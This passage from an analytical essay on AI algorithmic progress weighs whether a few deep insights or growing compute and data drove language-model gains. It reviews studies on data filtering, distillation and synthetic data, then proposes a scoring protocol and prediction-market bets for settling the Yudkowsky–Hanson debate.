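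Patel and Han also fitted a simple equation in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points to the score. The equation explained 88 per cent of the variance, leaving 12 per cent for noise and for any tendency of particular recipes to suit particular text. So a better recipe helps about as much with old text as with new, and the share of the gain credited to each of recipe and text depends little on which one a reviewer counts first. The result doesn't show that either gain would stay the same with more compute.

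The study's starting date favours data because GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the idea with the largest measured gain falls outside the study's window. In small experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured a roughly sixfold gain from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Multiplying the recipes' 3.7 by 6 gives about 22, which would cut data's share to 44 per cent. This is only an illustration, because it mixes a gain in loss with gains in benchmark scores.

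Patel and Han warned against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They thought its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable. They cite Millidge's later essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which gives an example. Inside a transformer, the scores that determine how much each token attends to the others can grow until training becomes unstable. A technique called QK norm prevents this by rescaling the numbers that go into those scores. It barely changes the loss of a small model, but Millidge considers it vital for training large ones. An experiment limited to 10¹⁹ operations would therefore show a gain of only about 1 from QK norm.

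They also suspected that better text matters less for large models. A small model can store little of what it learns, so junk displaces something useful, while a large one may be able to absorb the junk and still learn whatever is useful in it.

### Filtering with more compute

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this suspicion on Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time, often repeating the same text, and measured loss on three other collections.

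The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute and the best with enough. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to benefit from dropping most of the filters, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better without any filter. The strictest filter still lost when Mohri and colleagues gave it several times as much text, so having little text was not the only reason it lost. Models with 330 million parameters even learned something from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

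Whether filtering helps depends on how much compute there is relative to the available text. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat a standard filter called RefinedWeb after about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. If the trend holds for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would overtake the filter near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the study's estimate for the largest training runs. That extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in text, and the study didn't test mixture-of-experts models or any training after the initial stage. It is therefore very uncertain when filters will stop helping, but the experiments give no reason to think that they already have.

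As training runs get longer, the best data filter may become less strict long before filtering stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Apple that mixed a limited amount of high-quality text with plentiful ordinary text. The top 5 per cent of documents worked best until training reached about 5 billion tokens, after which the top 10 per cent did better because the smaller set had been repeated too often. Because smaller models are cheaper to run, leading laboratories train on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends for a model's size, so they will exhaust a strict selection sooner.

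The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, whereas a strict filter's advantage eventually shrinks. But the choice of training text still matters at much larger scales than Patel and Han tested. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites Nvidia's tests of models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. The average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with the best of three curated collections and 53.2 with the worst. That difference was larger than the gain from the architecture change the paper studied, though a different architecture change might have produced a larger gain.

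There is also some evidence that data work can help larger models more. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, better selection of training data added 16.7 percentage points to accuracy at 1 billion parameters, 15.6 at 2 billion and 21.2 at 4 billion. These three results don't establish a trend, because the gain fell between 1 and 2 billion.

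### Separating the method from the text

One way to classify data work is to share the method without the data and see how much of the gain remains. Suppose a laboratory gives a rival a short description of how it prepared its data, and the rival applies the method to raw material it already has. Any gain the rival reproduces is due to the method, and any further gain it gets only from receiving the finished data is due to content. The method can then count as an insight, but whether it is deep still depends on the size of its gain.

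Wider web scrapes are the easiest kind of data work for Hanson's supporters to count as content. A developer can get more text by running the same collection program over more of the web, which takes no new idea. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that using the raw web was itself a short, general idea. roon (2022), a pseudonymous commentator, recalled that researchers were "obsessed with cleaning their datasets" before they began training models on barely filtered scrapes. Under the handover rule, the gain from the first switch to web text counts as insight, and gains from later enlargements count as content.

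Patel and Han's 12-fold gain probably has little to do with the amount of data. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ operations uses about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. But a wider scrape also gives a filter more good pages to choose from, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the scrape from that of the filter.

Learned filters have a stronger claim to be insights. Typically, researchers collect examples of good and ordinary text, train a small classifier to tell them apart, and keep the documents it scores highest. A filter adds no text and can save compute, so it meets even the Median Group's strict definition of an insight. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) applied a new filter to web text from below the usual top tier. The filtered text beat the unfiltered top tier on reasoning and coding at every compute budget tested. Since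 the text was already available, the filter gets the credit under the handover rule.

Hanson's supporters can reply that the classifier's training examples reflect human judgement about what is worth reading, which is a form of content. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) weakens this reply by showing that models trained on filtered text sometimes did better than models trained directly on the high-quality examples, even when those examples were plentiful. The filter seemed to work largely by removing bad text, so its value can't come only from imitating the good examples. The reply is stronger for filters such as *TBDFiltering* (2026), which relies on quality scores from an existing language model and so uses some of what that model learned.

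Winning this argument would help Yudkowsky's side less than it might hope, because the measured steps are small. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company Reflection AI reports that its new quality classifier improved compute efficiency 1.35-fold over an earlier standard filter. Reaching Patel and Han's factor of 12 would take about eight gains of that size. Nobody has divided the 12 among individual ideas, so one or two large steps might still account for most of it.

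Patel and Han also mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many improvements in text collections look like the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. Such improvements would be poor examples of deep insight, but they could still make the foom scenario more plausible, since a project with enough automated researchers and compute might find many of them quickly.

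Expert-written data is the closest match to Hanson's original idea of content. Laboratories pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. They also commission practice environments, including close copies of sites such as Amazon and Airbnb. Millidge compared this to a large-scale return of expert systems, which are hand-built programs like Cyc. But experts now supply examples and training extracts the patterns, so Yudkowsky's supporters can claim the learning method as an insight.

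Under the rule, the laboratory's rival gets that method but not the experts' work. If the rival must hire its own doctors to match the laboratory's model on medical questions, most of the gain is content. The answer could change if training in a few fields improved performance in many others. One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that this was already happening to some extent, because Anthropic's Claude was getting better at Pokémon without having trained on it. The reader also noted that companies disclose little about their training data, which makes such claims hard to check. Until someone measures how much training in one field helps in others, a laboratory that buys new data for each new skill is doing roughly what Hanson expected.

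Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is the hardest case. Yudkowsky's supporters can point out that the idea fits in a sentence and works for many kinds of model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. That looks like a gain in training efficiency of about 33 times. Hanson's supporters can reply that the small model received knowledge that somebody else had already used compute to extract from text.

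The sensible rule is to count the compute used to train the larger model and divide it among all the small models made from it. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute and each small model takes 3, making one small model takes 103 units and distillation has saved nothing. Making fifty takes 250 units, or 5 each, which is a twentieth of what BERT took. Distillation is therefore useful for producing many models with little compute each, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't let the leading developer reach a higher level of ability with the same compute, because no better model exists to imitate.

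A similar problem affects synthetic data more generally. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) compared training examples written by models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The size of the model that wrote the examples mattered much more than the choice of filter. A rival who followed the same instructions with a weaker model would therefore get a smaller gain.

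Rewriting existing text is a better candidate for an insight. *Physics of Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which a model often couldn't answer questions about a fact after seeing it 100 times in identical words, but could when the training text worded it in different ways. The advice to vary the wording is short and reusable, and it needs no new facts. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one critic of Byrnes listed rewriting by language models among recent advances in algorithms. To apply the handover rule fairly, an experimenter would have to check that the model doing the rewriting added no knowledge.

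## Criteria that would make the claim testable

Disputes like the one over data are hard to settle once the results are in, because everybody can see which definition helps their side. In a review posted under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader compared predictions of this kind to astrology. The reader argued that a prediction may never have been a forecast if people still seriously disagree about how it turned out after its time is up. The few-insights claim fits that description, but reviewers could make it a forecast by agreeing on the scoring rules in advance. The protocol below is a proposal, and its cut-offs are partly arbitrary.

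### A proposed scoring protocol

Reviewers would first fix a period, such as 2027 to 2030, and take the best published method at its start as the reference algorithm. Otherwise one side could measure progress from just before the transformer appeared and the other from just after. Reviewers would assign each idea to the period when it was first published, but they would score the period again five years later, because good ideas can go unused. In a comment under *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gwern stood by an earlier suggestion that simpler designs might replace the transformer, even though two years had passed without a replacement, because architecture changes "can take an awful long time".

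The test should also specify the amount of compute, so that nobody quotes a gain from a small experiment as though it held for the largest models, or the reverse. Reviewers would measure each idea at the scale of the period's largest training runs and again at a scale that a university can afford. Comparisons at the largest scale will often be too expensive, so reviewers would have to extrapolate, label the result as an extrapolation, and check the curve at an intermediate scale. For example, the transformer's 352-fold gain over the LSTM rests on runs of at most about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A transformer run 500 times as large would take one modern chip about three days, so a much better check is affordable, though the LSTM run would take longer because an LSTM has to process tokens in order.

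The test would score loss and a broad index of benchmarks separately, so that people couldn't pick whichever measure suited them afterwards. This matters a great deal for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. The same techniques gain almost nothing when measured by loss.

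Reviewers would also have to count compute from every stage of training. According to Epoch AI, most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Suppose a model took 100 units in pretraining and 1 in post-training, and a reasoning model matches it with 10 units in each stage. Pretraining compute has fallen tenfold, but the total has fallen only about fivefold, from 101 units to 20.

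Several changes would count as one idea if none of them helps without the others, and as separate ideas if each helps by itself. Experimenters can check this by adding the changes one at a time. The rule prevents people from splitting or merging entries to alter the score. Reviewers also need a category for causes nobody anticipated. *What made gpt2-chatbot smarter (than GPT4)?*, a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, listed possible causes. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman then said that most of the progress came from post-training, which wasn't on the list.

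An idea would count as deep if its compute-equivalent gain was at least 10 at the frontier, the size that Amodei called "very large". Unless the number is fixed beforehand, reviewers can adjust the threshold until they like the count. In METR's work on the nanoGPT speedrun, each further 1 per cent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A tenfold gain equals about 231 such steps, which would cost about $580,000 if the cost per step stayed the same. The threshold is also easier to pass when the field is moving quickly. If methods improve 4-fold a year, a tenfold idea is worth 20 months of ordinary progress, but at 1.6-fold a year it is worth almost five years. Reviewers should therefore also publish the counts for thresholds of 3 and 30.

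The main score would be the log share of the three largest ideas, meaning the fraction of the total logarithmic gain that came from them. Unlike a count of ideas, this measures how much of the progress they produced. Yudkowsky's side would win if the share were above 60 per cent and Hanson's if it were below 40, with a draw in between. The three largest speedrun records contributed less than 40 per cent, so the score gives the right result for a contest that went much as Hanson would expect. The score means little over a short period, because three doublings account for all of an eightfold gain. At fourfold a year, the total gain after four years would be 256-fold, and three doublings would have a log share of 37.5 per cent.

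Using an incomplete list or multiplying overlapping gains inflates this score. Reviewers would therefore measure the total gain by comparing the complete new method with the complete old one. They would calculate the score twice, treating any unexplained gain first as many small ideas and then as one large idea, and would draw a conclusion only if both results supported it.

The handover rule would divide gains from data between ideas and content. The belief in scaling would be assigned a gain of 1, and growth in compute would be recorded in a separate column. These rules would stop Yudkowsky's supporters from crediting every larger computer to one insight and Hanson's supporters from counting useful new methods as growth in compute.

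### A trial run on 2012 to 2023

Published figures allow a trial run of the protocol but not a fair test, because anyone who chooses cut-offs now already knows the figures. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports Hanson's warning that people can't tell a theory that really explains the past from one they have fitted to it afterwards.

Yudkowsky's side wins easily if the total counts only better methods. Of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent on a log scale, and Chinchilla raises the combined share to 88 per cent. Mixture-of-experts comes third. If the gap between 3,360 and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 consists entirely of small ideas, the top three still account for 79 per cent of the larger total. If the gap is one large idea, that idea joins the top three and their share is 90 per cent. But only the transformer passes the tenfold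 threshold. Chinchilla's 3.7-fold gain would count as deep only if the threshold were threefold.

The conclusion changes if the total includes compute. Raw compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period, while a 3,360-fold gain is about three and a half orders of magnitude.

| What the total includes | Transformer | Transformer and Chinchilla | Compute | Side favoured |
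|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods only, total 3,360 | 72% | 88% | Not counted | Yudkowsky's |
| Better methods only, total 22,000, with the gap treated as small ideas | 59% | 72% | Not counted | Yudkowsky's |
| Better methods (3,360) and seven orders of magnitude of compute | 24% | 30% | 67% | Hanson's |
| Better methods (3,360) and compute growth from 2017 to 2023 only | 35% | 43% | 51% | Neither (a draw) |

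The last row is useful because the periods match only roughly. The seven orders of magnitude of compute cover about a decade, but the largest gains in methods came from ideas published in 2017 or later. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute behind notable models. Over six years that compounds to about 4,750-fold, or 3.7 orders of magnitude, and compute's share drops from two thirds to a half. With mixture-of-experts as the third idea, the top three ideas then have at most about 47 per cent, roughly the same as compute. The shares also depend on whether reviewers credit the idea or the compute first. In the seven-order version, the transformer's share would fall from 24 per cent to 7 if its gain were counted at the starting level of compute, where it was only about sixfold.

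At 10¹⁶ operations, a scale that almost anyone can afford, better methods give a total gain of only about 20-fold. Gains that don't vary with scale account for a factor of 2.6, which leaves a factor of about 7.7 for the transformer and Chinchilla together. Those two still account for 68 per cent of the total on a log scale, so progress is still concentrated, but neither idea reaches the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a decade of Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, would give a 32-fold gain. A university group with a constant budget would therefore have gained slightly more from cheaper chips than from all the better methods.

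The protocol separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that a few ideas produced most of the improvement in *methods* at the frontier, seems true. The second is that a few ideas, rather than resources, produced most of the improvement in *AI*. It is false if the total includes all seven orders of magnitude of compute. If the total includes only the growth since 2017, ideas and resources come out about even. Anyone betting on this history should say which claim they mean.

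### Could experts tell beforehand?

None of these scores shows whether people can recognise a deep insight before it has been shown to work, as a small team that hopes to overtake the world would need to do. To test this, organisers would ask a panel of experts to estimate an idea's compute-equivalent gain at 1,000 times the compute in the original experiments. The experts would make their estimates soon after the paper appears, before anyone has scaled up the idea. The organisers would seal the estimates until somebody had trained the larger models.

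The test has to record false alarms as well as hits. Suppose a panel reads 200 papers and picks ten as probably deep. Two of the ten later pass the threshold, and so do two of the other 190. Although eight of the ten picks failed, a picked paper was 19 times as likely to succeed as an unpicked one, and a laboratory that pursued only the ten would have found half the deep insights. That result would favour Yudkowsky's side. If the picks did no better than the rest, Hanson's doubts about recognising deep insights would look justified.

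Experts should also have to predict better than a simple extrapolation. Someone with no understanding of an idea can test it at three small sizes and extend the line through the results. If that is as accurate as the panel's predictions, the foresight came from experiments, and whoever has the most chips will have the most foresight.

Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to expect both methods to struggle. They found that the two largest gains look modest at small scales, and they suggest that some techniques may make small models worse and large ones better. Someone extending the small-scale trend with a ruler would reject such a technique, and so would most experts who had seen only the small-scale results. Someone who understood why the technique worked might not, so these are the best cases for showing that deep understanding adds something to trial and error.

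### The bet on "0 to 2 concrete insights"

In a 2023 comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader offered to bet on a version of the few-insights claim. The reader expected that within two to three years, some system would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency with extremely simple source code, and that its difference from GPT-3 would be best described as "0 to 2 concrete insights that improved things". The reader reasoned that the first system to reach a given level of ability is often full of hacks, which developers remove once they understand what matters.

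The offer led to a prediction market titled "GPT-4 performance and compute efficiency from a simple architecture before 2026". The title refers to a simple architecture instead of simple source code, and it omits the number of insights, which was the point in dispute.

Performance was easier to judge than compute efficiency. In March 2024, the programmer Willison (2024) counted four models in GPT-4's class, up from none a month earlier. One was Inflection-2.5, whose makers said it approached GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Willison remarked that he hadn't known GPT-4's training compute was public. The figure was not public, so anyone judging compute efficiency had to rely on outsiders' estimates.

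"Compute efficiency" could also refer to running a model instead of training it. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that laboratories have shrunk their models by training them on more text and by distilling larger ones. Both methods reduce the compute needed to run a model of GPT-4's ability, but the first takes extra training compute and the second relies on compute already used to train the larger model.

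The remaining conditions were hard to apply, as two models show. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is a dense transformer much like GPT-3 and performs about as well as the original GPT-4. But its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while outsiders usually estimate about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴, but its developers had redesigned the attention mechanism, divided most layers into hundreds of small experts, and done much of the arithmetic at low precision. A judge could count those changes as two insights or ten. GPT-4 wasn't simply a larger GPT-3 either. SemiAnalysis, a technology analysis firm, reported that OpenAI wanted to scale up 100-fold and found the dense design too expensive.

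The bet as worded therefore could not be settled, even though the reader had named a deadline and a level of performance. Llama 3.1 suggests that the reader was right about how little the core design had to change, but the bet's terms give no way to confirm this. A better test would be to add the two most valuable later changes to GPT-3's recipe and train the resulting hybrid on the same text as the new model. The reader would win if the hybrid needed at most twice the new model's compute to match its performance.

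Nanochat is close to what the reader had in mind, though at GPT-2's level. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, which gives the 600-fold saving over seven years. The program is short and readable, but Karpathy adds that many of its latest improvements came from the nanoGPT speedrun, where contestants found them one modest step at a time. Simple code can contain the results of dozens of small discoveries, so a program can meet one of the reader's two conditions without meeting the other.

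Vague wording has caused similar trouble elsewhere. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* is a market about the end of 2026. The new design must be "meaningfully different" from a standard transformer, "significantly better" in some important respect, and about as good at most other tasks. In May 2026 the market probability was 28 per cent, while one automated trader's estimate was 75 per cent. The trader's assessment was that Mamba-3, a design that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token, already met all the criteria. Another user told it to check them again. Their disagreement was about something that had already happened, as in the astrology comparison.

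Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* sets much tighter criteria. It specifies the architecture (the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 2025 proposal), limits the model to fewer than 100 billion parameters, and requires it to beat at least half of the GPT-4 results it lists. It still has a loophole, because only benchmarks that the developers choose to run count. Another Manifold question, about events in 2026, avoids this by relying on figures published by outsiders, such as Epoch AI's compute estimates and capabilities index.

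### What each side should predict

A bet covering 2027 to 2030 needs a base rate. If the transformer and reasoning both count as tenfold ideas, there were two in the 15 years from 2012 to 2026. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the four years of the bet is about 41 per cent, so one new idea would fit either view.

Yudkowsky's supporters should assign a higher probability to finding such an idea, perhaps 70 per cent, and Hanson's a lower one, perhaps 20 per cent. Finding one would then favour Yudkowsky's side by 3.5 to one, and finding none would favour Hanson's by about 2.7 to one. These probabilities are only suggestions, but each side should publish its own before the period starts.

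Supporters of the few-insights view should also predict that the top three ideas will account for more than 60 per cent of the gain from better methods. They should expect some of those ideas to work well on the compute available today, because an insight that helps only on much larger machines does little for a small team. The clearest evidence against their view would be a 256-fold total gain in which no single idea improved results more than twofold.

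Hanson's supporters should predict a long list of gains between 1.05 and 2, a top-three share below 40 per cent, and continued leadership by whoever has the most compute and data. They should also expect rivals to match any new method within about a year. If a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute took the lead through one new method and held it for two years, that would be strong evidence against their view. Reviewers would first have to rule out distillation, since a small company can gain ability by training on the outputs of a larger company's model.

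In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes makes the bolder prediction that a new kind of AI will replace language models. Its abilities would not depend on training data, and an efficient version would need very little compute to go from random starting values to AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind. Developers could then test ideas much faster, which is one reason he expects a sudden takeoff.

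If that happened, Yudkowsky would have been right about compute as well as about insights. It would be strong evidence for his view, because Hanson's view makes it very unlikely, but its absence would be only weak evidence for Hanson's. Suppose Yudkowsky's supporters give it a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and Hanson's give it 1 per cent. The evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 15 to one if it happened, and Hanson by less than 1.2 to one if it didn't.

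Byrnes's prediction also has no deadline and no figure for "very little", so he could hold it indefinitely. One possible limit is the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3. His forecast would fail if the first AGI of a new kind needed more than that, or if it learned most of what it knew from human writing. It would also fail if language models reached AGI through the usual improvements. Before AGI arrives, the most useful evidence would be small systems that learn unfamiliar subjects from scratch and keep improving on a single machine. A series of small systems that do well on puzzles and then stall would count mildly against him.

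### Gaming and secrecy

Any fixed threshold gives people an incentive to aim for it. Four changes that each contribute a factor of 1.8 combine to a factor of 10.5, so a laboratory could publish them under one name and claim a deep insight. Testing the changes separately would expose this, and reporting several thresholds would make passing any one of them less valuable. Training for the benchmarks is harder to prevent, but reviewers could keep some tests private and measure loss on text that people wrote after the models were trained.

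The easiest way to exaggerate a new method's gain is to tune the old method poorly. Honest researchers can also do this by accident, as Gundlach and colleagues may have done with the LSTM. The best remedy is to let the opposing side tune the old method, so that neither side can blame the result on a poor baseline. Hanson's supporters would get a budget to make the LSTM as good as possible, and Yudkowsky's supporters would do the same for the predecessor of each small refinement.

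Secrecy is a more serious objection. One Manifold market asked whether code-davinci-002 was among the models OpenAI had trained to predict GPT-4's performance. OpenAI hadn't published the answer, and the market ended without a yes or a no. Manifold's *Will a language model comparable to GPT-4 be trained* asks whether somebody will train such a model with about a tenth of the energy by 2028. Its organisers expected training details to be hard to estimate, so they agreed to accept anything within roughly a factor of ten of the threshold. A model that used as much energy as GPT-4 could therefore count as a success.

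Reviewers can widen their error bars as long as they declare a draw whenever the plausible range includes both verdicts. They can also score open models, whose developers publish their methods, and wait for the leading laboratories' older secrets to become public. But companies may guard their most important ideas most closely, and relying on open models would then make progress look more even than it was.

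The laboratories could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing their ideas. Amodei has already given the typical sizes of Anthropic's compute multipliers. If each company also told an auditor how many multipliers above 1.2, 2 and 10 it found last year, and which of them still worked at full scale, reviewers could calculate the concentration score.
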